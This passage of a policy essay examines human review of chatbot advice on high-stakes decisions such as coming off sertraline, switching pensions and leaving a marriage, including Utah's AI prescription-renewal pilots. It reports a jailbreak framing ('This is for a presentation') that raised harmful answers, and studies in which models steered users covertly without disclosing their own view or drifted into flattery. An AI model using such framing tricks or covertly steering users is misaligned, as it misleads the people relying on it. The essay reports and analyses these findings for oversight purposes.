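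*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's later work on the problem. In internal tests on long conversations where the danger became clear only gradually, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The announcement does not give the rates before and after, so readers cannot tell how many failures remain.

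### Friends, hypotheticals and slow decisions

Some conversations would be ambiguous to a human reader too. A user who writes "My sister wants to come off sertraline" may mean his sister, or he may be asking about himself. If he means his sister, the decision is still high-stakes, because it affects someone close to him. But a consultation with him would achieve little, since the pharmacist would need to talk to her.

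Hypothetical questions may come from a novelist, a nursing student or someone who wants to avoid attention. A rule that exempted such questions would be easy to evade. Stamatis and colleagues repeated a published safety test that adds "This is for a presentation" to risky questions. With that sentence added, GPT-5.1's rate of harmful answers about eating disorders rose from 58% to 83%, although GPT-5.2's rate hardly changed.

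The product could ask users whether the question is about them. Some people would lie, but the honest answers would remove many false alarms with little effort. Current chatbots do not always ask when they should. Baek and colleagues found that about one in six advice requests in their largest log were long but said little about what the person wanted. The models tended to give these users short, vague answers without asking for clarification.

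Timing can be ambiguous as well. When the patient writes that he "stopped for a while", he may mean two years ago or last week. The first is background that a pharmacist should know, while the second may call for review today. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), which tests models against clinicians' labels, suggests that models have difficulty making this distinction. Llama-3.3-70B identified 91% of cases of current active suicidal thoughts but only 55% of past cases, though the test seems to have included only about a dozen of the latter.

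Other decisions take weeks. The wife may discuss her marriage in thirty separate conversations, none of which looks decisive on its own. Access to earlier conversations would probably make such a decision easier to recognise. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies what people use chatbots for, and it became substantially more accurate when it had several conversations from the same user.

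OpenAI now carries some information from one conversation to the next in "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In internal tests across several conversations, these changes improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The system does not cover other subjects, so it would not track a failing marriage or a plan to move a pension. It also cannot help if the user switches to another company's chatbot.

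### The privacy cost

In the invented example, the company has to scan a million conversations to find the few thousand that need review. Many people may accept automatic scanning but object to a human reading what they wrote. If employees did the second check, they would open 19,880 conversations that needed no review. If a model did it instead, and worked as well as in the table's second row, employees would open only 1,988 of these. An automated second check therefore protects privacy as well as saving staff time.

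OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an existing feature that combines automatic detection with human review. Adults can nominate someone they trust. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small trained team then reviews the situation, ideally within an hour. If the team shares the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no transcript. This is enough to prompt a phone call but not for a pharmacist to check a tapering plan, so a medication review would have to disclose more or rely on the patient to repeat the details.

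A note in the chatbot's memory that a user is thinking of leaving her husband could put her at risk if he knows her password. Notes that expire quickly reduce this risk, but they are less useful for decisions that take months, which most need memory.

Flags would also be valuable to advertisers. Hengesbach and Winters report that Meta has used chatbot conversations to target advertising since December 2025, and they want lawmakers to ban the practice. A flag meaning "about to move a pension" would interest companies that sell investment funds. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes for sensitive traits, such as a user's vulnerabilities, could make manipulation or surveillance easier. A law that requires companies to create these flags should forbid them from using the flags for any other purpose and set a deadline for deleting them.

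Privacy-protecting research methods offer limited help. Sharma and colleagues used software that grouped similar conversations and summarised each group without revealing individual users. A company can use this method to learn how often people delegate decisions, but not to identify the particular person whose decision needs review.

Auditors can find the cases the detector misses only by reading some unflagged conversations, which they couldn't do if everything were deleted. A random sample like the 600 from Ash would expose far fewer people than a permanent archive, but it would give only a rough estimate of how many cases the detector misses, because so few of the sampled conversations would need review.

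## What the product should do before the user acts

After a detector flags a conversation, the product's response can range from adding a sentence to refusing to act. The table lists eight responses, from weakest to strongest.

| Response | Does anyone else examine the decision? | How the user can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | No | Ignore it |
| Referral to a professional | Only if the user goes | Stay at home |
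| Helping the user think, with no verdict | No | Ask again, or ask another chatbot |
| Waiting period | No | Act before it ends |
| Message to a trusted contact | Only if the contact learns what the decision is | Nominate nobody |
| Live hand-over to a professional | Yes | Decline the call |
| Specific recommendation held back until a reviewer has seen it | Yes | Ask another chatbot |
| Block on an agent's action | Only if a reviewer can lift the block | Do it by hand |

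A law requiring companies to "respond appropriately" to high-stakes decisions would let them use only the steps in the first half of this table, none of which requires a second person to take part.

### Disclaimers and referrals

A chatbot can include a disclaimer that it is not a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. This takes almost no effort and doesn't delay the user, yet disclaimers have nearly disappeared from medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rate kept falling afterwards, from 12.4% for 2023 models to 7.5% for 2024 models. None of the four 2025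 models attached a disclaimer to any answer about medication.

The researchers counted only statements about the model's own limits, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not qualify. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) used a scale that included referrals. Four models answered 227 real patient questions in July 2025, and 97% of the answers indicated that the person should consult a medical professional. Grok 3, which was tested in both studies, gave no disclaimers in the first and an explicit or urgent referral in 89% of its answers in the second. Models seem to have stopped saying they are not doctors but to still refer people to medical professionals.

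The 97% does not cover the patient on sertraline, because the researchers left out anyone who already had a diagnosis or treatment for the complaint. The models recommended professional care more strongly as urgency rose, but three of the four told most people to see a professional even when the researchers thought online advice was enough for the moment. People who get this advice for every minor complaint may ignore it when they need care.

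There is little evidence that disclaimers make people more careful. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people fifteen chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The answers also differed in accuracy and tone, so the survey could not isolate the disclaimers' effect. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found that a disclaimer's placement made no significant difference, but surveyed only 52 people. One participant said the disclaimer increased their confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. Both studies are weak, but their results fit the UK trial, in which most people followed the advice despite a warning.

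OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats a bare disclaimer as a failure. In one example, a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. A reply that says only that the model is not a licensed adviser breaks the rules. A good reply mentions that broad index funds suit most people better, suggests consulting a licensed professional and offers to lay out the case for and against Acme. In the October 2025 version, this rule is a default that deployers building on OpenAI's models can override. A legal duty to refer users to professionals would therefore have to bind deployers as well as the developer.

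Referrals also fail if the user doesn't act on them, and neither medical study could check whether anyone did. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update for conversations about mental and emotional distress cut ChatGPT's unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, but that figure likewise doesn't measure whether distressed people found help.

A product can at least make a referral easier to follow by specifying whom to call and what to ask. Instead of "Consult a healthcare professional," the message could read "Ring the pharmacy that fills your prescription, say you want to come off 100 mg of sertraline, and mention your earlier relapse," which the patient could do in his lunch break.

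### Helping the user think without giving a verdict

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) describes another approach to personal dilemmas. If someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons rather than give an answer, "guiding—not deciding". The company said that new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon.

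This suits the wife better than a referral, since no profession can tell her whether to stay married. It also addresses delegation, because a model that follows the policy will leave the choice to her when she types "just tell me, stay or go". But the model can still push her towards one option without giving a verdict.

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six models for this kind of steering, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6. They used 220 questions with no correct answer, ranging from public policy to whether to stand up as soon as a plane lands. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in new conversations, they posed as users who leaned one way or the other and asked for help. Two AI judges scored which side each reply favoured.

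On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, while the other four models each did so in no more than a quarter of theirs. On moral dilemmas, which are probably the closest of these subjects to the wife's question, every model argued for its own side more strongly than on any other subject.

Much of the steering was hidden. When the researchers posed the questions as hypotheticals, the model criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies if it had chosen the opposite side, and in 16% if it had chosen the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view. Pradhan and colleagues did not focus on break-ups, but a list of pros and cons could easily tilt in the same way. If the model gives the wife six reasons to leave and two to stay, it has in effect advised her to leave.

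Long conversations may make this worse. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash on 2,400 prompts about romantic relationships. In follow-up replies, the models became more likely to accept the user's premises and endorse the user's moral position. A model that begins with "only you can decide" might agree a few messages later that the husband is selfish.

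A chatbot that avoids giving a verdict can also fail someone in danger. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) describes a Reddit post in which a woman writes that her husband monitors her phone, criticises her friendships and times her trips to the grocery store. The most popular reply calls this controlling and tells her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano suggests "an open conversation about boundaries" and couples counselling, which could put her at greater risk if he is violent.

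That reply fits a wider pattern. Van Nuenen compared four low-cost models with the top comments on 11,565 Reddit posts about relationships, using word lists to measure how strongly each reply favoured leaving. On 153 posts where most commenters favoured leaving, many of them about abuse or threats to safety, the top comments scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57. Reddit is a harsh standard because its voters reward blunt advice, and more expensive models might do better. But the models still held back from advising people to leave on posts that all four had classified as harmful, so better detection alone would not have fixed the problem.

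A rule against chatbots giving verdicts needs an exception for danger. A chatbot can let a wife decide whether to stay in her marriage and still tell her that her husband's timing of her shopping trips is a warning sign of abuse.

### Waiting periods and trusted contacts

During a waiting period, the product could hold the wife's draft message until morning, or schedule the saver's fund switch for three days later with a button to cancel it. The delay works only if the product is holding something the user needs. If the wife can already see the draft, she can copy it into her phone without waiting.

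The closest feature in ChatGPT is a reminder to consider taking a break, which appears during long sessions. It interrupts the conversation rather than the decision, and the user can dismiss it by tapping "Keep chatting".

An overnight delay might stop a user from sending an angry message, but the South Korean evidence suggests it would rarely change a settled decision, since waits of less than three weeks had no measurable effect on divorces. Waiting also provides no new information, so a saver who has misunderstood the charges will probably still misunderstand them a few days later.

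A trusted contact could supply a second opinion, but OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature covers only self-harm. ChatGPT first suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact. If OpenAI then sends an alert, it asks the contact to check in, not to assess a decision, so the feature is not a human review in the sense used here.

A deployer could extend the idea by letting the patient arrange in advance for the product to notify his sister if he ever plans to change his dose. She might remember how the last relapse began. This would be much less intrusive than a compulsory reviewer, because he would have chosen both the person and the trigger while he was well.

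A feature that alerts a contact the user has nominated typically fails because nobody has set it up. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the same weakness in ChatGPT's parental controls, which alert parents only if they have created an account and linked it to their child's. A lonely user may have no one to nominate, and some users will nominate the wrong person.

### Live hand-over and withheld recommendations

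In a live hand-over, a pharmacist joins the chat or calls the patient. The product should show the patient the summary it plans to send and let him correct it, so that he doesn't have to repeat himself or reveal more than he wants to.

ChatGPT can now get much of the information needed for a medical hand-over. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* presented the service in January 2026 as "supporting, not replacing" care from clinicians. It began as a separate space for a limited group, and OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced its release to US adults in July. Users can connect Apple Health and their medical records, which lets ChatGPT draw on their medications, test results and recent visits. It might see the patient's earlier relapse even if he forgot to mention it. The July announcement encourages users to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider but describes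 no way to reach one from the chat.

More than 70% of early testers' health conversations took place outside the dedicated space, so a rule that covered only a company's "health product" could miss most of them. OpenAI warns that a medication may stay on a connected record after someone stops taking it, so checking the records might not reveal that a patient had already quit.

The number of users is a major obstacle to live hand-overs. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. If one in a thousand of them needed a ten-minute call with a pharmacist, the calls would take 50,000 hours a week. That would require nearly 1,700 pharmacists, each spending 30 hours a week on calls. A company can provide human review for rare emergencies, as the small team behind Trusted Contact does, but medication questions are far more common.

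A product can instead hold back its specific recommendation until a reviewer has checked it. The patient immediately learns why he should not stop suddenly, but has to wait for the doses and dates. The *Model Spec* already tells OpenAI's models not to recommend specific treatments or medication in conversations about mental health. But it provides no reviewer who could recommend them instead, so for the patient this is a refusal. He may ask another chatbot, or stop all at once without a plan.

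To reduce that risk, the product should never withhold safety warnings, and it should give the patient cautious general guidance if no reviewer is available by a set deadline.

### Blocked actions and confirmations

The strongest response is to prevent an agent from acting at all. In May 2026 OpenAI previewed personal finance tools for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Quartz (2026) reported that users can connect accounts at more than 12,000 institutions, but ChatGPT can only read the data, not move money. Its advice can still be very specific. The Paypers' *OpenAI and Plaid partner to offer personalised financial advice* gives the example of telling users which credit card to pay down first and by how much, based on their balances.

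Read-only access protects people from an agent that misreads an instruction or that a fraudster has hijacked. But they can still open their banking app and carry out a bad recommendation themselves.

Some limits exist only in a company's policies. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users to automate "stock trading or other investment transactions", which would probably include the saver's fund switch. It also forbids automated decisions "without human involvement" in areas such as credit, housing and insurance. Users are responsible for following these rules, which they may never have read, and the rules do not specify who the human must be.

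A model can also refuse a task because of the user's condition. In one *Model Spec* example, someone who has not slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. In the recommended reply, the model encourages the user to rest and to talk to a mental health professional or a loved one, instead of searching for flights. The user can still book on a travel site, but the refusal at least creates a pause.

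More commonly, a product asks the user to confirm. Health in ChatGPT, for instance, may do this before some sensitive actions when it shares health information through another connected service. This can prevent a mistaken disclosure, but it is not human review, because the user's own judgment is what needs checking. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the scenario, thought that inaccurate medical advice was accurate. The researchers judged accuracy without a clinician, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, people who believe bad advice will usually confirm when an agent asks if they are sure.

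Users can also get tired of confirming. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before it uses connected health data, but users can turn the prompts off by choosing to always allow access. That is reasonable for data access, but if an agent offered the same setting for pension transfers, users who chose it would lose even the check for misread instructions.

A drafter can close this loophole by requiring that someone other than the user review the action and see the reasons for it as well as the amount.

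### Controls on advice and controls at a gatekeeper

A control on advice works only in the product that has it, so if one chatbot makes the saver wait, he can open another. His pension provider is much harder to avoid, because it receives his request whether the idea came from ChatGPT, Claude or his colleague. The provider also doesn't need a classifier or access to his conversations, since he requests the switch on a form.

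But the form does not show why he wants to switch, so the provider cannot tell that a chatbot convinced him the new fund is safe. The provider could ask whether he took advice and from whom, and list "AI chatbot" as a possible answer. He could lie, but he would have little reason to if an honest answer led to a free ten-minute call instead of a refusal.

A pharmacist gives similar protection when the patient wants a new drug or a higher dose. If he stops taking his tablets, the pharmacist can at most notice, perhaps weeks later, that he has not collected his repeat prescription. Calling him then might catch a relapse early, but would be too late to prevent an abrupt stop.

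The wife can get a break-up message from the chatbot without any check. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users had Claude script their romantic messages could run to 100 exchanges or more. Only the deployer was in a position to intervene in these conversations. A deployer could have the chatbot ask what the user wants to say before it writes anything, or produce a rough draft for the user to rewrite.

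If the user must go through a gatekeeper before acting, any compulsory review should happen at that stage, and the chatbot should mainly help the user prepare for it. Without a gatekeeper, the chatbot's response may be the only safeguard. The user can leave at any time, so the help must be quick and useful enough to be worth staying for.

### The patient, and an emergency

Suppose a deployer has pharmacists on call. The patient writes that he has taken 100 mg of sertraline for two years, feels fine and wants to stop. The product could respond in six steps:

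1. It tells him straight away not to stop suddenly, explains that doctors usually lower the dose gradually, and lists the symptoms that need urgent help.
2. It asks whether he has already changed his dose, whether he has relapsed before, what else he takes and why he wants to stop now.
3. It offers a call with a pharmacist and shows him the summary it would send.
4. It holds back specific doses and dates until the call. The pharmacist hears about the relapse, suggests a slower plan and asks him to involve his doctor.
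5. It leaves the decision to him. If he rejects the pharmacist's advice, it does not keep arguing, but it still helps him watch for symptoms.
6. If he has agreed to a follow-up, it asks how he is a week after the first reduction.

If no pharmacist is free within two days, the product gives the user general guidance, says that nobody has reviewed it, and keeps looking for one.

Suppose he replies at step 2 that he stopped five days ago, has barely slept and thinks everyone would be better off without him. The *Model Spec* treats such an indirect remark as a possible sign of suicide risk. The product should set aside the tapering plan and ask directly whether he might hurt himself. It should give him the local emergency number and a crisis line, and offer to connect him to a person immediately, bypassing any waiting period and the pharmacist's queue.

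His words alone should trigger this response, whatever test results or records he has shared. The chatbot should stay in the conversation until someone has reached him. If he has nominated a trusted contact, the deployer can alert that person too. But OpenAI aims to review such alerts within an hour, which is too slow to be the main response to immediate danger.

### The saver, with no adviser available

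A saver tells an agent to move his £80,000 pension into a fund his colleague recommends. The agent fills in the provider's form, but before submitting it, explains what it can check without an expert. His current fund charges 0.3% a year and the new one 1.2%, so he would pay about £720 more in the first year. The new fund also invests in a single industry. The agent asks when he plans to retire, what other savings he has and how he would cope if the fund lost a third of its value.

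It then suggests that he consult a regulated adviser whose fee does not depend on whether he switches funds. He contacts three, but two do not accept clients with pensions as small as his, and he cannot afford the third. If the rule made no exception, only people with larger pensions or more spare cash could use the agent to switch funds.

The product could stop insisting on a consultation after ten working days if the user has made a real effort to find someone. Meanwhile, it could suggest moving only a tenth of the pension to limit any loss. A friend who understands investments could go through the figures with him. The colleague who recommended the fund would be a poor choice because he has already made up his mind.

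When the ten days are over, the agent shows the saver the charges and his earlier answers before he confirms the switch. No other person has reviewed his decision, but he has seen the facts and had time to think about them. If the form is marked as completed by an agent, the provider can also have an employee call him on the number already on file and ask what he thinks he is buying. That call might also expose a hijacked agent.

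Letting him proceed is easier to justify than letting someone give up a guaranteed pension. He can probably switch back later, although he would not recover any money he lost in the meantime.

### The wife, when the trusted contact is the danger

On most evenings, the wife may need little from the product. She describes a year of quarrels about money and asks whether she should leave. Without giving a verdict, the model points out that it has only her side of the story, asks what would have to change for her to want to stay, and offers to help her find a counsellor, or a solicitor who can explain what would happen to the house. If she wants to send her husband a long message at midnight, it offers to keep the draft until morning, and she can refuse.

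Then she mentions that he checks her phone and times her trips to the shops. She named him as her trusted contact some months ago. The product should avoid anything that might alert him, including notifications on her phone and notes about leaving in the chatbot's memory. It should not encourage her to talk things over with him, make her wait, or require her to prove anything. It should ask whether she can safely use this device, tell her that what she describes is a warning sign of abuse, and suggest that she call a domestic violence helpline from a phone he cannot check.

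If she writes later that night that she cannot go on, the system for detecting self-harm could alert the man she fears. ChatGPT would warn her first, and she could remove him as her contact, but she may be too distressed to find the setting. OpenAI does not describe any check for whether the contact is part of the danger.

The deployer could tell its reviewers to look for signs of abuse before they send an alert. If they found any, they could arrange for a trained crisis worker to contact the user in a way she has said is safe. The warning that ChatGPT shows her could also include a "Don't contact this person" button, and pressing it should not notify that person.

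## Making the human check effective, and deciding when to relax it

The pharmacist who calls the patient about his sertraline may be too rushed to notice that his plan is dangerous. A law can require the call, and a company policy can require a "qualified" person to make it, but neither guarantees that she will notice a problem.

### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer needs to know about the kind of decision she is checking. A pharmacist will usually know how fast people can come off sertraline, while a surgeon with many more years of training may not. A deployer could test candidate reviewers on old cases that contain known mistakes and count how many of the mistakes each one finds.

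The pharmacist reviewing the chatbot's decision also needs facts the chatbot may not have collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written for a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, compares a full medical record with a list of filled prescriptions. Only the record might show a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for anyone taking an antidepressant like sertraline. A pharmacist who reads only the chatbot's summary may miss such a diagnosis and approve a plan that is wrong for the patient.

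A reviewer may be able to check a dose in five minutes, but needs longer to find out why a patient wants to stop taking a medication. If the deployer pays reviewers per case, they have a reason to skip that question and finish sooner.

The reviewer must also be able to change the outcome. If she checks advice before delivery, she must be able to rewrite or withhold it. In a consultation, she has authority only over the advice. Either way, she needs an option for "I can't tell from this", because reviewers who can choose only "approve" or "reject" will lean towards approving many unclear cases.

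Finally, nobody should reward the reviewer for agreeing. The British Steel advisers had that incentive because they earned a fee only when a client transferred. A salaried reviewer can face a milder version. If a regulator lets the company drop human review once agreement is high enough, every disagreement costs her employer money. Having an outside body employ the reviewers, or at least re-check a sample of their work, would reduce the pressure.

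### Automation bias

Even a competent and independent reviewer tends to check a machine less carefully once it has been right most of the time. This automation bias can lead her to accept a wrong dose because the chatbot proposed it, or to overlook a question about earlier relapses because the chatbot never raised it.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, to test how errors in AI advice affect doctors' diagnoses. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The trial was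 small, and current chatbots are wrong far less than half the time. However, doctors may be less alert to errors when they are rarer.

Experience seems to help, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI. The most experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

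One remedy is to make the pharmacist write down her own view before she sees the chatbot's plan. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested measures of this kind with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. With these measures, people relied less on wrong AI advice than when the AI only explained its answer, but they liked the most effective designs least. A company that asked its reviewers which screen they preferred might therefore choose a less effective one.

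A deployer can also mix known errors into the queue, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to baggage X-rays. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the company can roughly estimate what share of real ones they catch. The software has to remove the plans with planted errors before anyone can send them to a patient.

Reviewers' skills may also fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop. If the AI did cause it, a pharmacist who has spent two years approving AI-written tapers may be worse at catching errors than when she started, and a test she passed when she was hired won't reveal the decline.

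### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, draws a harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rested on the untested assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that people mostly cannot, so the policies themselves do harm. They reassure the public and let agencies adopt flawed algorithms on the grounds that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that human.

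Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public would have a say before an agency adopted the algorithm.

There are several replies. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that correcting errors is only one reason for involving a person. A human can also slow a process down, treat someone with dignity, or take responsibility for the result. The wife might value talking to a counsellor even if the counsellor never finds a mistake in the chatbot's reply. But someone who defends a review requirement on these grounds should stop claiming that it prevents harm, and has to explain why the wife must have the conversation even if she doesn't want it.

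Green was also writing about governments, which can decline to buy an algorithm. People already ask chatbots about their tablets, and removing the pharmacist would not stop them. Weak review could therefore still be better than none, as long as it doesn't make anyone less careful, which the British Steel case suggests it can.

Neither reply answers his demand for evidence. A drafter can meet much of it by requiring the deployer to measure and publish how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

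### Utah's plan for withdrawing review

Utah has tried starting with full human review and then removing it in steps. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules to let a company test a product. In January 2026, the company Doctronic launched an AI system that renews prescriptions under such a waiver. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title.

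The system can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose. The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes sertraline, so the patient could use the system to stay on 100 mg but not to plan how to come off the drug.

The list leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. According to the state's memorandum, it also leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this exclusion looks incomplete. The same memorandum mentions that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a listed diabetes drug, and proposes blood tests for people taking chlorthalidone, a listed blood pressure drug.

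A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software checks the photo against Surescripts, a network of prescription records, and passes the case to a physician if a newer prescription shows a different dose. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software sends the renewal to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician's review.

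Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision after the prescription has gone out. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and the cases the AI passed to a human are reviewed quarterly.

The signed agreement sets the 250 as a count of patients across the whole pilot, but Fortune (2026) described it as 250 renewals per medication category, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The drug list uses at least nine classes, so a rule of 250 per class would require at least 2,250 checks before any automation. Under the signed agreement, if each patient renewed one drug and the drugs were equally popular, physicians would see one or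 two patients per drug.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Two later Utah pilots do have pass marks. In one, described on a Utah Department of Commerce page, Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. In the other, described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), Nolla Health uses an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne.

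| Pilot | Checked before issue | Checked afterwards | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: renewals of about 190 drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | Measures named, no pass mark |
| Legion: renewals of psychiatric drugs such as SSRIs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement with physicians, then over 99% |
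| Nolla: first prescriptions for acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients, then 10% a month | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events, written state approval |

The company promises that two physicians will independently judge each case in Nolla's first stage, although ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions only one. Two independent opinions are worth paying for at the start because they show how often physicians disagree with each other.

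### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the data sheet that the state published in May 2026 on Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the other 9%. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

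The agreement rate is also reported as 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second physician looked at the case when the first wanted more information, and that at least one physician approved the renewal in 97% of all cases. The 91% figure is the rate at which a reviewer agreed with the AI.

The 97% figure can only be higher than the 91%, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. If the AI and the first physician both missed a drug interaction, the case counts as agreement in both figures. The choice of figure could also decide whether a system passes: Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95% target with 91% and meet it with 97%, though it would miss Legion's 98% target either way. A rule that relaxes review at a certain agreement rate has to define agreement before the results come in.

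Out of 1,000 requests at these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would accept about 655 of them and question 65. A second physician would then approve about 43 of the 65, leaving about 22 that neither approved on the information available. The first physician may have delayed 43 patients unnecessarily, or the second may have been too lenient. Only a check against later blood tests or outcomes could show which.

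The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged whether renewal was appropriate given what the AI had gathered. This tests the AI's reasoning better than it tests whether the AI asked the right questions. If the AI never asked about a recent hospital stay, the physician would usually not know to ask either.

Utah has since told its medical licensing board that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other, according to the state's slides, *Healthcare AI*. This is a sensible standard because no system can match every physician when physicians differ. However, the physicians and the AI could still all miss the same problem.

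The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that no serious harm had come to light by about three months in. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thinks ordinary users are unlikely to run into them.

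### The licensing board and the state's answer

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued on medical grounds that a renewal is a decision, in which a physician adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and new interactions, and asks whether the drug still works. Without these checks, they wrote, people may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

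The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting and invited board members to help examine the data.

This seems right as a defence of what was happening in April, but it does not fully answer the board, because the agreement is designed to end the review that made the pilot safe. Green's worry applies here, since the physicians in phase one made it easier to defend a programme whose later phases have far fewer of them. The American College of Physicians objected to renewals without a physician's review at the time, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to human review becoming "episodic rather than continuous".

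The state makes a better argument when it compares the AI with ordinary practice. According to its memorandum, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at each one. Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill with no prescriber involved. If the realistic alternative is a quick look at each request, an AI that always asks about side effects could be an improvement. But the state concedes in the memorandum that emergency doctors and pharmacists can see or talk to the person, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness.

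The dispute changed the pilot. The state proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring physician visits and extra screening for blood thinners and some other medicines. According to the state's slides for the board, one drug has come off the list. The state also decided that Doctronic should encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment. A requirement would have shut out many people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate the memorandum cites. There was no plan for an independent evaluation when Mello's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) appeared in March, but the state has since started one.

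Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Its original 12-month term ran to 24 October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to a year. Utah widened the programme in October by approving three more health pilots, which could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). This time, the state announced outside evaluators at the start (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

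### What 250 cases can prove

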